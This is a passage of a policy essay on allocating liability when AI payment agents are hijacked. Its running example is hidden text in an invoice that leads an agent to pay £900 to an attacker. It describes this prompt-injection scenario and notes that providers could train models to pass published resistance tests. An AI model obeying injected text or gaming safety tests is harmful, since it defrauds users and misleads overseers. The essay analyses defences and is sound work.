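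A company that breaks the rules can face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. The penalties matter because they can apply even if few victims make a claim. Customers can also take disputes to a single complaints body, AFCA (Insurance Business' *AFCA gets the job as Australia's scams dispute authority*). But Australia, unlike Singapore, has no fixed order for who pays, so somebody may have to divide one loss among a bank, a telecoms company and a platform.

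The government designated the three industries in May 2026, and the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026) have been in force since the end of August. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected start for most duties, so it is too early for results.

There is no evidence yet from these schemes that tying liability to security measures reduces fraud when several industries are involved. Governments are willing to try it, but the rules will need to specify in some detail the order in which parties pay and the wording of their duties.

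### Measures that a rule for agents could name

A security measure is a good basis for assigning liability if it prevents a lot of theft for its cost and an outsider can easily tell whether a company had it. For example, it is easy to check whether a shop's terminal reads chips, and about as easy to check whether a deployer verifies every new payee before its agent pays.

A model's resistance to prompt injection is harder to specify because it is a matter of degree. Louck and colleagues found resistant and vulnerable models at similar prices and even from the same company, and concluded that a purchaser "cannot specify, verify, or buy" resistance. A rule could require the provider to run a filter, but then even a useless filter would satisfy it. The rule could instead require a minimum score on a test. Louck and colleagues have released a test with 1,544 scenarios, which they suggest running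 before each new release of a sample agent. But providers could train their models to pass any published test, so an independent tester would also need to invent new attacks.

| Company | Possible measure | Evidence that it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Verify new payees and changed bank details | A first payment to an account, with no record of verification |
| Deployer | Set spending limits and enforce them outside the model | A signed mandate with the limits left blank |
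| Model provider | Pass a recent independent test with adaptive attacks | No pass for the version of the model that the agent used |
| Sending bank | Stop or query a payment when the payee's name doesn't match | The bank's own record of the name check |
| Payment processor | Accept each signed mandate only once | Two payments under the same mandate |

The deployer's measures are the best place to start, because the evidence for them is strongest and they don't require agreement on how to test a model. A test for providers could follow once testers agree on a method that predicts real thefts reasonably well.

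Card networks could set these measures fastest, since they already write rules for registered agents. But a network may prefer measures that shift losses onto merchants, as Creti and Verdier's model suggests. No card network governs ordinary bank transfers, so a financial regulator would probably have to set the measures for those. Guidelines like Singapore's have the advantage that regulators can revise them without new legislation.

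Certification could give deployers another reason to comply. Under the scheme Zhang and Xu propose, a certified agent would need clear authorisation from the user, a way to revoke it, and records that an auditor can inspect. If customers' banks currently block a deployer's agent, the protected access that comes with certification might be worth far more to the deployer than avoiding liability for a few thefts.

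### Proving who lacked a measure

After a theft, investigators would need to reconstruct what happened between the invoice's arrival and the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes an auditable chain that runs from the source data, through the model's inference and the agent's decision, to the action and its effects. The chain includes an entry for each handoff between agents.

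For the £900 payment, such a record would contain:

1. the original invoice, including the hidden text
2. the filter's result, if the provider ran one
3. the version of the model and what it output
4. any attempt to verify the new account
5. the payment order sent to the bank.

The invoice would show that an attacker was involved. A missing filter result would point to the provider, and a missing verification would point to the deployer. If both were missing, the deployer would pay under the example rule.

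The deployer would hold most of this record and might benefit if it were lost. The law could therefore assume that a security measure was not taken if the deployer has no record of it. The EU text has a similar rule for payment monitoring, under which a bank must refund the customer if it can't provide evidence that it monitored payments. A licensed company that starts payments from customers' accounts must also prove that no fault in its part of the process affected a disputed payment. Under such a rule, Halifax could not have benefited from destroying Alain Job's card and the code that might have settled his case.

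Keeping a log isn't enough if the deployer can rewrite it after a theft. The deployer could send the bank a hash of the log with each payment order, which would reveal later changes without giving the bank the customer's emails. The deployer would also have to keep the log long enough, because EU customers will have up to 18 months to report a payment. If it deleted its logs after six months, it would often have no record of the payment in dispute.

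Signed mandates are better evidence of whether a payment broke the owner's limits than of why the agent made it. If the owner authorised payments only to existing suppliers and the agent paid a stranger, the mandate proves that someone failed to enforce the limit. A mandate with no limits suggests that the deployer never asked for them or that the owner declined to set any, and the deployer's records should show which. But if a hijacked agent stays within the limits, only the log can show that hidden text influenced it.

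Under the EU text, a record that a customer passed strong authentication is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Courts should probably treat a valid mandate with the same caution.

### Meeting the standard and stopping there

A company that escapes liability by adopting one security measure has little reason to do more. Suppose the provider could spend another £5,000 to improve its filter so that it stopped three-quarters of thefts instead of half. With the deployer's check in place, losses from theft would fall from £18,000 to £9,000. But the provider already complies and pays for no thefts, so it would gain nothing from the improvement.

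One remedy is to make companies share the losses that remain when they all comply. If the provider paid 60% of those losses, the better filter would save it £5,400, slightly more than the filter costs. Both companies would still have good reason to take their basic precautions. Australia's general duty to take reasonable steps might also help, because it could apply to a company that follows its code but ignores an obvious new attack. But it would bring back disputes over what counts as reasonable, which naming specific measures was meant to avoid.

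Standards also go out of date. Developers release new models every few months, but the European Commission will have five years from the regulation's entry into force to review the rule on platforms and seven to review the rules on fraud. A duty to verify new payees should age fairly well, since thieves will always need somewhere to send the money. A duty to run a particular filter could be obsolete within a year, but companies would keep paying for the filter because it protected them from liability. The EU's monitoring rule partly avoids this problem by requiring banks to take account of "known fraud scenarios", which change as criminals do. Goh and Tok note in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* that Singapore's regulators added a duty of fraud surveillance after public consultation.

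Small deployers may find a required measure too expensive. If the £20,000 check costs the same however many users a firm has, it works out at £2 per user for a deployer with 10,000 users and £40 for one with 500. Without any precautions, the smaller firm's users would lose an average of £9,000 a year in total to thefts, which is less than the check costs, so it isn't worth running. Under a liability rule, the firm can skip the check and pay for the thefts. A law requiring the check would force it to waste money or close. Liability is therefore better for small firms, but only if they can pay when a theft happens, which may mean requiring insurance.

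Australia considered size-based tests for digital platforms. The *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* discusses thresholds of 200,000 Australian users a month and global revenue of A$1 billion. Exempting small deployers of AI agents would be risky, because fraudsters could concentrate on their agents and the exempt firms could undercut safer rivals.

*Shared Liability*, a 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that making more companies share liability would harm innovation and that compulsory refunds could encourage false claims. British evidence on false claims is fairly reassuring so far. The concern about innovation is more serious for model providers, which may not know how deployers use their models, than for deployers that could avoid most of the liability by running a cheap check.

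### Refund first, argue later

Working out who lacked a security measure takes time and money. With both precautions in place, the example still has 20 thefts a year. If settling who was at fault costs more than £400 per theft, the disputes cost more than the £8,000 a year that the conditional rule saves compared with making the deployer liable for everything. An auditor could reduce this cost by checking once a year that the filter and the payee check were running, instead of investigating them after each theft.

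Even a cheap investigation could leave the owner waiting for the £900. The owner's bank could instead refund the money at once and recover it later from whoever lacked a security measure. In *Payment services* (October 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union endorsed refunding first and recovering later for unauthorised payments. A customer of a Polish bank had entered her login details on a fake website and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day, and could then seek the money back if it proved gross negligence. A bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its reasons to the authorities.

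The new EU regulation would weaken this protection. A bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigated, and then refuse it. Banks might routinely argue that giving an agent access to an account was grossly negligent, and many victims would then wait up to three weeks for an answer.

Refunding first is most attractive when losses are small. Suppose an investigation costs £150 and reliably detects false claims, which make up one claim in 20. Refunding every £900 claim without investigating would cost an average of £45 per claim in false refunds, less than the investigation. For claims above £3,000, investigating first would be cheaper. Australia's government proposed a similar threshold in May 2026, under which companies would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. Automatic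 refunds could attract more false claims, though. If one claim in five were false, investigating would be worthwhile even for a £900 claim.

After a bank quickly refunds a customer, the firms involved should still investigate the theft and settle the loss among themselves. Otherwise the bank bears it, and the companies that could have prevented the theft pay nothing and don't learn from it. Banks could group claims by deployer and settle them every month, which would also make it easier to spot the same fraudulent invoice sent to 50 customers. A deployer could still go bankrupt before repaying the banks, so they would probably want proof of insurance before admitting its agent.

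The order also affects how carefully users behave. An owner who had turned off a required payee check after a clear warning could receive the £900 immediately, then have to repay it once the bank had used the deployer's records to prove that the owner had done so. Recovering the money would be slow for the bank and sometimes not worth the expense. But the cost of delay would fall on a company that handles disputes every day, rather than on a small business that may need the money for wages.
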